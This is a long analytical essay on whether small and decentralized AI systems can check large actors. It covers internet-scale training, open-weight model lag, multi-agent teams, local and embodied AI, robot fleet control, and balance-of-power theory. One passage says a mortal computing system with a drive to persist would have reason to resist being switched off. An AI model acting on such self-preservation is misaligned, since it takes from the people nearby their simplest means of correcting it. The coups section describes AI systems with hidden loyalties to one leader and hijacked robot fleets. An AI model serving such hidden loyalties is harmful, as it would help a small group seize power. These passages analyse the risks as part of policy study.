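When many machines train a model in a data centre, each typically holds a copy and processes its own share of the data. After every step the machines average their proposed adjustments so that the copies stay identical. This would be impractically slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange of adjustments would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

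In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which the machines communicate much less often. One round goes like this:

1. Every participant starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Participant r trains alone on its own data for H steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θ_r.
3. It works out how far it has moved: Δ_r = θ − θ_r.
4. The participants exchange these differences and average them.
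5. Everyone updates to θ_new = θ − α · (1/R) · ΣΔ_r, where R is the number of participants and α sets how much of the average to apply. The next round starts from there.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two participants end up with 0.90 and 0.94. They have lowered it by 0.08 on average, so with α = 1 both restart from 0.92. If they do this once every 500 steps, they send a five-hundredth of the data they would send by synchronising at every step, and the model is only slightly worse.

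The loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies drift apart between exchanges. Going from one participant to eight hurts the result about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a single data centre to reach the same result, which is a large extra requirement for a movement already short of compute.

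Later methods also make each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) split the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each. They round each of these to 2 bits and add 12 bits to record its position, which reduces each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants add most of what they left out to the next round's differences, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Because they exchange only once every 30 steps, the total reduction is more than 4,000-fold.

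All this requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis, a company that organises public training runs, instead splits the model into stages and puts one on each volunteer's machine. The machines must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. Snewin calculates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that for a model of 7.5 billion parameters, each transfer would take about 5 seconds over a 100-megabit connection. Pluralis designed a model whose intermediate results can be compressed a hundredfold, cutting each transfer to a twentieth of a second.

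### The largest runs over the internet

Lidin and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone could join without permission, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded contributors. The machines alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communicating, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. To catch freeloaders and saboteurs, a validator tested whether each participant's update improved the model on a small batch of data. It penalised participants whose updates helped less on their assigned data than on random data, a sign that they had copied somebody else's work.

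The resulting model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, though Llama was ahead on some tests of common sense. This is impressive for a group of strangers working over the internet, but they were well equipped. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. They also exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company.

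Pluralis came closer to the idea of ordinary people pooling their machines. In its May 2026 run, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that the run took 40 days and that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a data centre of H100s would have, and the model learned nearly as well as one trained centrally for comparison. In an earlier Pluralis run, machines dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only a tenth of their peers.

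The participants in this run shared the work more than the control. Pluralis operated the gatekeeper that admitted machines and assigned them to stages, so it could have kept people out, or a government could have ordered it to. Avraham and colleagues also want to stop anyone from extracting the full weights from the network, so that the contributors can earn money from the model. A hospital using such a model could not have its own copy, so it would depend on the network much as it now depends on a company, although no single owner could cut it off.

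Neither run came close to the frontier. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, the 72-billion-parameter run used about 5 × 10²³, a thousandth of Grok 4's total, and the Pluralis run used about a twenty-thousandth of that total. Epoch AI had found the same thousandfold gap for the largest internet runs up to December 2025. The gap to today's best models is probably wider, since their developers rarely publish such figures and the compute used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year.

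Training over the internet has been growing faster, at about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both rates continued, it would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would run out of computers to recruit. It compares internet training with two other networks. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, simulated proteins on people's home machines. At its peak speed, it could have trained a model of about GPT-4's generation in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, which pays its members, runs on equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money would have bought enough AI hardware for a frontier training run in 2025. Payment might therefore attract enough machines where volunteering would not. But it also attracts professionals with racks of data-centre chips, and a network of those would be a less convincing check on concentrated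 power.

Home machines have better prospects in reinforcement learning, the stage of training when a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts often takes more than 90% of the time in this stage, and separate machines can do it with little communication. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which people's Macs generate the attempts and a single data-centre chip updates the model. Another company, Prime Intellect, has used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. But the volunteers in such projects start from a model that somebody else trained.

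### Large firms can spread out too

Anything that makes distance matter less in training also helps companies with data centres in several places. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Microsoft plans to connect sites in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what it would take to train one model across 23 American sites with a combined 10 gigawatts of power, about the output of ten nuclear reactors. The sites would need 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Laying and equipping it would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres.

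Each link in that network would carry about 100 million times as much data as a home connection. The sites could average their adjustments after every step in a quarter of a second, so they would not need DiLoCo's compromises. Companies would still rather build one giant campus, because it is simpler to run. But if no power company can supply the campus, they can build several smaller ones, so local electricity shortages will limit them less than one might hope.

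Training over the internet is therefore unlikely to help small actors overtake large ones, and is more useful as insurance. Small systems depend on a few companies that give away strong models. If those companies all stopped, a coalition of universities and enthusiasts could still train a useful model, though at present it would be of roughly 2023 quality.

### How far open-weight models trail

Because of that dependence, the quality of freely available models largely determines how strong small systems are. In the latest measurement, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The lag may be similar in other fields, since Kimi K3, released in July, was about level with the best public models from early in the year.

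This gap is much smaller than the difference in resources would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways poorer developers might make up for this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. For each, Epoch AI asks whether it helps poorer developers more than richer ones, since an approach that helps both equally would leave the tenfold gap unchanged.

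Many small developers probably can't match a few large ones at invention, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and richer firms can pay more for researchers. Copying is quicker than inventing, and several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, especially from rivals who publish their work.

Training on a stronger model's answers, often called distillation, helps developers who are behind catch up. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. The method works less well for models small enough to run on a phone, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold, and that distilled models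 may do better on well-known tests than in general use.

Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. A leading company could reserve its best models for itself or selected customers, and the lag could then grow. The lag could also grow if the leaders' own AI sped up their research, or if a developer changed its mind about giving models away, as Meta seemed to be doing in early 2026.

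Whether a delay of six or seven months matters depends on the job. An auditor checking a hiring algorithm for bias can probably use last year's model. Someone defending a network against a newly released model may not be able to wait that long.

### Teams of small models

If no single small model is strong enough, several might be stronger together. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), by Pappu, El and colleagues at Stanford, Emory and Apple, tested this with teams of four language models that had no assigned roles or leader. Each model answered a question alone, then the team discussed it for four rounds and voted.

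On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the team got 28% right, while its best member got 29% alone. Teams also scored below their best member on the other four tests, usually by a point or two, though on one mathematics test the team scored 63% and its best member 73.5%. The study's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, comes from a stricter comparison with an ideal team that picks a correct answer whenever any member has one. That ideal team would have scored 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the real team's 28% is 41.1% lower.

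So the teams had the knowledge but failed to use it. When the researchers told a team which member was strongest on each question, it scored 36% and beat its best member on four of the five tests, but real teams seldom have that information. A plain majority vote without discussion did worst, at 14%, presumably because the weaker models outvoted the stronger ones.

Another experiment shows how the knowledge gets lost. Four models had to rank 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon, and one model, the expert, had NASA's answers. Even when the others knew this, the team's ranking was about 80% further from NASA's than the expert's was. The models tended to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater should not move up the list, but another model proposed moving it to eighth place as a middle ground. Larger teams did worse. However, the tendency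 to compromise also meant that a saboteur with the worst possible ranking did little damage, which could be useful to a coalition that a large actor might infiltrate.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on practical tasks such as browsing the web, fixing software and analysing company finances. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and total compute the same. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the members could work on separate parts of the problem. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, a team of agents working independently did 70% worse than a single agent.

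The best predictor of whether adding agents would help was how well one agent did alone. Once it succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents usually made things worse, because coordination took effort and there was less room to improve. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of further configurations on two software tests. They call it a practical rule, not a universal law. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found no such crossover in customer service, where the single agent did better at every level of ability and cost far less. This may be due to the particular team tested, whose planner couldn't see the tools the other agent was using. But customers also reveal what they want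 gradually, which makes it hard to divide the work in advance.

None of these experiments compared a team of small models with a much stronger single model. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents of equal strength, so their largest gain, an 80.8% improvement on financial problems, doesn't show whether small models can match a stronger one. If a small model solved 30% of a set of such problems, that improvement would bring its team to 54%. A strong model that solved 60% alone would still be ahead, and its owner could run a team as well.

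Teams are more likely to do well when answers are easy to check. A tester can confirm whether a software flaw lets an intruder in, and an investigator can look up a suspicious payment in the accounts. The members then don't need to agree or work out who the expert is, because one correct finding is enough. With such checks, the teams in the study by Pappu and colleagues could reach the ideal team's score of 47.5%, well above the best member's 29%. The advantage comes from the models knowing different things, so a thousand copies of the same model would gain much less.

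## What does a body or a fixed location add?

A small system can have information that a larger model lacks if it is located where the larger model has no sensors. A sensor downstream of a factory measures what the factory releases, whereas a model in a distant data centre has only what somebody reports to it. An embodied system has sensors and motors, while a local system runs on a machine that its users own, but people who hope for this advantage from small systems often speak of "embodied" and "local" AI as if they were the same.

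An AI system can be local without having a body, or the reverse. In Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Tang describes an agent that writes code while she sleeps. It has no body but is local, because it runs entirely on her laptop. She calls it a kami, the name she also gives to the bounded public-service systems she proposes. A humanoid robot that gets its software and instructions from the manufacturer's servers has a body but isn't local in this sense, even if it never leaves its owner's kitchen.

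### Sensing, control, independence and correction

Bodies and sensors provide first-hand information. Friston and colleagues give the example of a school of fish, which can detect how light changes across a wide area although each fish senses only the brightness around it. They also cite the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety", by which a controller needs at least as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls. A single on-off switch can't keep forty flats at forty different temperatures, but either forty thermostats or one distant computer with forty outputs could. The law is therefore a reason to have many points of control, but it doesn't determine who should own them.

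The same goes for sensing, because a company can stream video from a million cameras to its data centre. For a check, it matters more that someone other than the large actor holds the measurements. If fishermen downstream of a factory own the sensor, the factory can't quietly alter the readings.

Physical control of equipment also depends on who can send the commands. A solar inverter, the box that converts a solar panel's output into current the grid can use, sits on the wall of its owner's house for years, but the manufacturer may still be able to turn it off remotely. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) barred new models of foreign-made connected inverters, citing a finding by national security agencies that foreign firms could turn them off this way.

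The other two advantages come from running locally. A laptop model keeps working when the network is down or a provider ends the service, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. The people around it can also correct it more easily, which Tang considers more important than the gain in privacy. She has spent three years fine-tuning a model on her own laptops to draft her emails, and says any machine with 16 gigabytes of memory can do this. She can replay each computation her agent makes, so if it does something odd, she can find where it went wrong. Few owners would do that themselves, but they could hand the record to somebody they trust.

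The people nearby can also misuse the system. If a household robot obeys whoever set it up, a violent husband could set it up and use it against his wife. She might be safer if an outsider could overrule him.

### Knowledge that cannot leave its machine

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a much stronger tie between an AI system and its place, which he called mortal computation. An ordinary model is "immortal" because its weights give essentially the same answers on any suitable computer, so it can outlive every machine it runs on. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that this consistency takes precisely made chips and a lot of energy. In mortal computation, each chip instead learns to use its own physical quirks, so what it has learned is lost when the chip breaks.

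One such chip is a grid of tiny adjustable resistors. Inputs arrive as voltages, and each resistor passes a current in proportion to how easily it conducts. The currents add up where the wires meet:

I_j = Σ_i G_ij · V_i

V_i is the voltage on input i, G_ij is the conductance of the resistor between input i and output j, and I_j is the current at output j. The conductances are the model's weights, so the chip multiplies and adds where it stores them. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) says that in a conventional computer, moving data between the processor and separate memory chips uses nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

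Factories can't make two of these chips exactly alike. Suppose a weight in a network should be 1.00, but the resistor that sets it on chip A conducts 10% more than its setting. Training on chip A will settle on a setting of about 0.91, which produces the correct weight. If somebody copies that setting to chip B, where the corresponding resistor conducts 10% less than its setting, the weight comes out at 0.82. A large network copied this way would contain billions of such errors. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that learning can work around the differences between chips, but that this specialises each network to its own hardware.

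This would make a takeover harder. A thief who copied the weights would get a model that didn't work on other hardware. A manufacturer couldn't send new weights to every machine, or collect what all the machines had learned and merge it. Brin's "Soul Kernel" would stay in one piece of hardware because the rules required it, whereas a mortal system couldn't run anywhere else. Anyone who wanted its knowledge would have to take the machine or train another to imitate its answers, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

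The protection covers what the machine has learned but not what it does. An attacker could still lie to it, or give it orders if it accepted them from strangers. Whoever supplied its electricity could cut the power.

Tying a model to one body would severely limit its capability. Digital copies of a model can pool what they learn by averaging, as the machines in an internet training run do, and Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any person. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn to stock shelves. If 10,000 digital robots pooled their experience perfectly, they would gain those 1,000 hours in six minutes. Real experience overlaps, so they would need longer, but 10,000 mortal robots would each need the full 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Their owners also couldn't make backups, and would learn little about one robot from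 a safety test on another. Slight electrical noise would make it hard to replay a decision exactly. The owners would therefore lose some of the means of correction that Tang values.

Ororbia and Friston nevertheless think mortal computation may be necessary for human-level AI, because they believe intelligent behaviour comes from a system's drive to keep existing in an environment that could destroy it. AI's progress since 2023 has come overwhelmingly from digital models, which supports Hinton's judgement that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge. A drive to persist would also be a problem in a neighbourhood machine, because the simplest way for people nearby to correct the machine is to switch it off, and it would have a reason to resist.

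Owners can get much of the protection, with fewer drawbacks, from a digital robot that installs only updates they have approved. A central provider can't rewrite such a robot, but its owner can still back it up, test it and choose to share what it learns. Today's commercial robots are digital, so their independence depends largely on who can change their software.

### Who makes the robots and who can change them

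Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robots. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide and another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The sources agree more closely on where the robots come from, with Chinese makers accounting for more than 97% of global shipments (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026).

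In the third quarter, three Chinese companies shipped most of the world's humanoid robots: AgiBot 28.8%, Unitree 26.1% and UBTech 19.8%. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported these Counterpoint figures in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). AgiBot's share had been 43% in the first half of the year and UBTech's under 5%, so the ranking can change fast. But the five largest makers' combined share was almost unchanged at 85%. As with AI models, customers can choose among several suppliers, but one government has authority over nearly all of them.

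Many of these robots stay connected to their makers after they are sold. Unitree advertises continuous software updates over the internet for its G1 humanoid. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, monitored its connections and found that it sent detailed information, including sound and images, to outside servers without asking or notifying the user. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot-security company and examined only one model. However, the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also reports flaws that affect entire Unitree fleets, including one shared by several of its humanoid and four-legged models. The survey is more cautious about motives, and recommends measuring what the robots send, where it goes and whether owners can turn it off before drawing firm conclusions about surveillance.

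Makers also have a commercial reason to keep their robots connected. IT之家 reports that Galbot, one of the five largest, runs unstaffed shops and uses their sales data to keep improving its AstraBrain system. A shop that disconnected its robot would protect its data but might miss improvements made with other shops' data.

Attackers can exploit such connections too. In early 2026 researchers discovered a flaw that gave outsiders access to live video, sound and maps of people's homes from thousands of home robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes this case and an earlier flaw that let an attacker take over a robot and use it to look for others nearby. The national security agencies feared that flaws like the earlier one could produce a "humanoid botnet", a network of hijacked robots that spreads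 by itself.

In response to such cases, the FCC barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots on the same day it barred the inverters. The ban exempts models the FCC had already approved, but the agency can revoke those approvals, according to Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026). Approved robots may keep receiving software updates until at least January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. An American with a Chinese robot therefore depends on the maker to write each security fix and on the US government to allow it. An owner who refuses all updates to stay independent leaves known flaws unfixed.

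### One order to ten thousand robots

AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026), so a fleet of 10,000 from one maker is realistic. Suppose a government facing mass protests unlawfully orders robots to keep people out of public buildings.

In the first fleet, the maker controls the software. It signs an update with a secret digital key, and the robots check the signature and install the update overnight. In the second, each of 10,000 owners must approve any change to their own robot. Assume that the maker has a 5% chance of going along with the order, and that each owner does too.

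On average, 500 robots obey in either case, but the risks are very different. If the maker controls the robots, there is a 95% chance that none obey and a 5% chance that all 10,000 do. If independent owners control them, the number that obey is almost always close to 500. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22, so even 600 would be very unlikely. Five hundred robots scattered around the country could cause trouble, but 10,000 acting together could close every ministry in the capital.

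The government can also change the odds. It might raise the maker's 5% to 50% just by threatening a few executives. Putting the same pressure on 10,000 owners would take thousands of visits, and people would notice.

The calculation assumes that the owners decide independently. If they all get their software from the same project and press "accept" without reading, the second fleet will behave much like the first. An attacker who finds a flaw that all the robots share can exploit it without any owner's approval.

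Central control is better when the order is a good one. If the batteries catch fire, the first maker can limit charging on every connected robot that night. If half of the second fleet's owners take more than a month to install the fix, 5,000 homes are still at risk a month later. In a reasonable compromise, the maker would write updates, an independent tester would examine them and the owner would decide whether to install them. Every robot would also have a physical stop button. A remote switch that could only stop robots would be simpler, but a government could use it to shut down the delivery robots of a city that depended on them.

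### Force without soldiers

Robots can also remove an existing check on power. Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Leaders could have AI systems built to be loyal to them personally. Someone could also hide such loyalty in systems that appear to serve the state, or a small group could keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself.

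Soldiers' refusal to take part has helped defeat real coups. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish Civil Guards seized parliament with its members inside, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos condemned the coup on television, most commanders kept their troops in barracks, and the attempt collapsed the next day. The plotters had enough force to take the building, but they needed the rest of the army to join them. If the army had been made up of AI systems and one office had held the key to update them all, the other commanders' reluctance would have made little difference.

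Humanoid robots are far from replacing an army. Makers had shipped about 38,000 in 2026 by the end of September. In the first half of the year, more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026). Military robots are likely to matter sooner than those used for entertainment. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* reports that the US determination behind the ban describes uncrewed ground vehicles and four-legged robots as increasingly central to war, including for attacks. But all these machines still need people to maintain, charge and transport them, and those people can refuse.

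As one remedy, Davidson and colleagues suggest that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers. Under the assumptions of the example above, splitting 10,000 robots equally among five independent makers would reduce the chance of a plotter getting most of them from 5% to about 0.1%, but the chance of getting at least 2,000 would rise from 5% to 23%. The split is therefore worthwhile only if the rest of the army can defeat 2,000 robots.

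A large robot fleet with a single point of control would be an obvious target for hijackers, so the person commanding it might not be its owner or maker. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos will reach rival companies and eventually open models, and that far fewer people will then be needed to disrupt a state at a critical moment. Spreading powerful AI would reduce the danger of exclusive access, one of those Davidson and colleagues describe, but it would also give more groups the means to hijack other people's robots.

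Fear of a coup can become a reason to concentrate power. A LessWrong reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* raised the possibility that leaders might put their own allies in charge of AI companies, or speed up the race with China, in the name of preventing a coup. American robot policy already shows a mild form of this problem. The FCC's ban is meant to keep foreign companies and governments from commandeering robots in the United States. Only the Department of War can grant individual exemptions, and K&L Gates notes that the process is designed to help producers move their manufacturing to America. Building robots there would make it harder for the Chinese government to control them, but easier for the US government to do so.

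Locally controlled robots could help people resist a usurper because nobody could commandeer them all overnight, though they would be little use in a battle against military robots. A usurper needs ports, hospitals and power stations to keep running, so a general strike can bring one down. Strikes would lose their force if centrally controlled robots took over much of that work. If thousands of separate owners controlled the robots instead, those owners could refuse to let them work.

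## When can many weak actors hold back one strong one?

A strike succeeds only if enough people join it. If only thirty robot owners out of thousands kept their machines at home, a usurper could easily replace those robots. Scholars of international relations have long studied a similar problem among states, which they call the balance of power. The best-known theory is that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others join forces and prevent it. Economists who study conflict have added formulas for how much an advantage in strength helps. Most of this work is about kings and armies, but it helps show what a coalition of small AI users would need.

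### The rule of one half

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, model countries that hold different amounts of a single resource, which they can use to fight. Leaders want more of it, but they care most about their country's survival. A country or coalition wins if it has more than half of the total. The other countries can therefore block a strong one by allying, unless it holds more than half by itself.

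Suppose three countries have 120, 100 and 80 units of resources, and the two strongest plan to divide up the weakest. The weakest can save itself by giving 30 units to the strongest, which leaves the three with 150, 100 and 50. The strongest now has exactly half of the total. It would join another attack only if it gained something, but any gain would give it more than half, enough to overpower its partner. The partner therefore refuses, and all three countries survive. The weakest has given up more than a third of its resources, so this kind of balance can keep every country alive on very unequal terms.

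Nobody in the example has to keep a promise. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, studied this with a model in which no outside authority enforces agreements. They concluded that in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one", self-interest alone keeps every state in existence.

Applying the rule to AI requires a measure of strength. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the rest could easily block it by that measure. Measured by business spending on models through an API, Anthropic's 55% share would put it over the rule's threshold. Computing power is probably the better measure, since a company can't use its market share to overpower others. The answer also depends on who the large actor is, because the US government can give orders to all the American companies at once.

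### What an advantage is worth

Under the rule of one half, 51% always beats 49%. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, used a more gradual approach, in which the result depends on how decisive the contest is. The standard formula is:

p_i = R_i^m / (R_1^m + R_2^m + … + R_n^m)

R_i is the amount of resources actor i puts into the contest, and p_i is its share of the outcome, or its chance of winning if the winner takes the whole prize. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. *The theory of contests*, a survey of this research, opens with the simplest case, m = 1, in which an actor with twice a rival's resources gets twice the rival's share. With m = 2 it gets four times the rival's share, and with m = 4 sixteen times.

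A high m can let one side take everything, because each win provides resources for the next fight. Suppose two sides start with 60% and 40% of the resources, and each fights every round with what it won in the last. With m = 2, the stronger side has 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. With m = 0.5, its share falls to 55% after one round and 52.5% after two. Hirshleifer concluded that a system without a ruler lasts only if m is low enough and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. The second condition matters for volunteer projects, which can run out of money for electricity even if nobody attacks them.

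Now suppose one actor holds 40% of the resources and sixty others hold 1% each. By the rule of one half, the sixty can block it. With m = 2, the large actor's share if they act as one is:

40² / (40² + 60²) = 1,600 / 5,200 ≈ 31%

If they act separately, it is:

40² / (40² + 60 × 1²) = 1,600 / 1,660 ≈ 96%

The sixty have the same resources in both cases. How much their unity matters depends on m:

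| Decisiveness (m) | Large actor's share if the sixty act as one | Large actor's share if they act separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 96% |
| 4 | 16% | Over 99.9% |

When m is below 1, the small actors do better separately. Competition for customers may be fairly close to this case. Most large companies use several families of models, so a supplier with a slightly worse model can still keep some of their business. Seizing a capital city is much more decisive, since whoever holds the ministries can give orders to everyone else. Small actors therefore most need to unite in the contests where losing would harm them most.

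The weak actors also need to work together efficiently. If the coalition in the example wastes a third of its strength on meetings, duplicated work and incompatible software, its 60% counts as 40%, and it only ties with the large actor. That much waste is realistic. Pluralis' run on volunteers' machines was 63% efficient, and at that level the large actor's share would be about 53%. Incomplete membership also weakens the coalition. If forty of the sixty join and the rest fight alone, the result is roughly a tie, and if only thirty join, the large actor gets 63%.

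All these figures depend on the ratio formula as well as on the guess that m = 2. In an earlier note, Hirshleifer pointed out that economists had neglected an equally interesting family of formulas, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of the ratio. Under a difference formula, an actor that doesn't fight an armed opponent may keep something, instead of getting nothing as it would under the ratio formula, so staying out of the fight is more attractive.

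### How coalitions come apart

Suppose the prize in the example is worth $1 billion and the sixty split whatever they win equally. If all of them take part, they win 69%, or about $11.5 million each. If one member stays out but still collects a share, the coalition's strength falls from 60 to 59, and everyone's share falls by about $120,000. If taking part costs $1 million, that member is $880,000 better off. When all sixty reason this way, nobody takes part and they all get nothing, although each would have gained about $10.5 million after costs if everyone had joined.

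Economists call it free-riding when people benefit from a group's work without contributing. A coalition can discourage this by giving the benefits only to members who contribute, as a club does. That works for a shared model or a pool of computers, but not if the coalition forces a company to stop degrading its answers without notice, because customers who did nothing also benefit. Duettmann hopes personal AIs could negotiate conditional pledges, which are more promising in that case because a member who withdraws could bring down the whole agreement.

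A weak actor may also side with the strong one. If it expects the others not to resist, it expects the strong actor to win and wants to be on good terms with the winner. When enough weak actors do this, their expectation can come true. In 853 BC, about a dozen kings, including those of Damascus and Israel, fought the Assyrian army together at Qarqar in Syria and apparently halted its advance. In the 730s BC, Damascus and Israel attacked the small kingdom of Judah, and its king, Ahaz, sent silver and gold to Assyria and asked for help. Assyria conquered Damascus and then Israel. Judah survived but had to pay tribute to Assyria.

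The large actor can encourage such behaviour by buying off members. Each member who switches sides takes its strength from the coalition and adds it to the large actor's. In the example, the sides become equal if ten of the sixty switch. Each of the ten would have received about 1.15% of the prize in the united coalition. The large actor could pay them 1.5% each and still keep 35%, more than the 31% it would have got against all sixty.

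In the third century BC, the Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin bribed the chief minister of Qi, its easternmost rival, and Qi neither prepared for war nor helped its neighbours. Qi was the last to fall, surrendering without a battle in 221 BC.

The large actor can win over coalition members with access as well as money. In June 2026, the US government let selected American companies use Mythos again before it lifted its order for everyone else. Whatever the government's reasons, those companies then had less incentive to fight the order on behalf of foreign users.

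### The record of states and foragers

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) found that states often failed to combine against a rising power. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* covers eight cases that textbooks on international relations rarely discuss, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. In several of them, one state conquered or dominated the rest. European history makes such balancing look more dependable, because coalitions eventually defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

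In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) separate a claim about behaviour, that threatened states mostly respond by balancing, from a claim about results, that most systems of states have two or more leading powers. The two differ because states can try to balance and fail. To test the claim about results, they counted how many decades different systems had spent under each distribution of power. The survey covers more than forty systems over 7,500 years, and Oxford University Press (2019) reports that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Europe was exceptional in never falling under a single power.

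We can't infer from this that small AI systems have an even chance, because counting by decades gives a lot of weight to long-lived empires, and states differ from AI projects in many ways. For instance, states have territory, which takes an attacker time to occupy. But the history does show that we can't assume the weak will combine once the danger is obvious. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarises a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, although a weak version might be consistent with it.

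Balancing seems to have worked better when there were only three powers. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three such systems: the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's empire, China's Three Kingdoms, and China again in the sixth century. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, since neither could leave the work to somebody else. By the same logic, the second- and third-largest AI companies might restrain the largest better than sixty small groups could. But three-power systems were also more warlike, and when one power suddenly declined, the other two rushed to prey on it. All three systems eventually fell under a single ruler, with Rome taking over the Greek kingdoms from outside.

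Much smaller groups have kept would-be rulers in check more reliably. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many bands of hunter-gatherers stay egalitarian because their members constantly work at it. If a man boasts or starts giving orders, the others gossip about him, laugh at him and ignore his commands. If he persists, they may drive him out, leave him behind or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate it.

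The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded one such killing among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man had killed three people, and the community ambushed him in daylight. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died both men and women stabbed the body with spears. Everyone shared the responsibility, so his relatives couldn't single out one killer for revenge. When members of a coalition are afraid to go first, acting together in this way removes much of the risk of retaliation.

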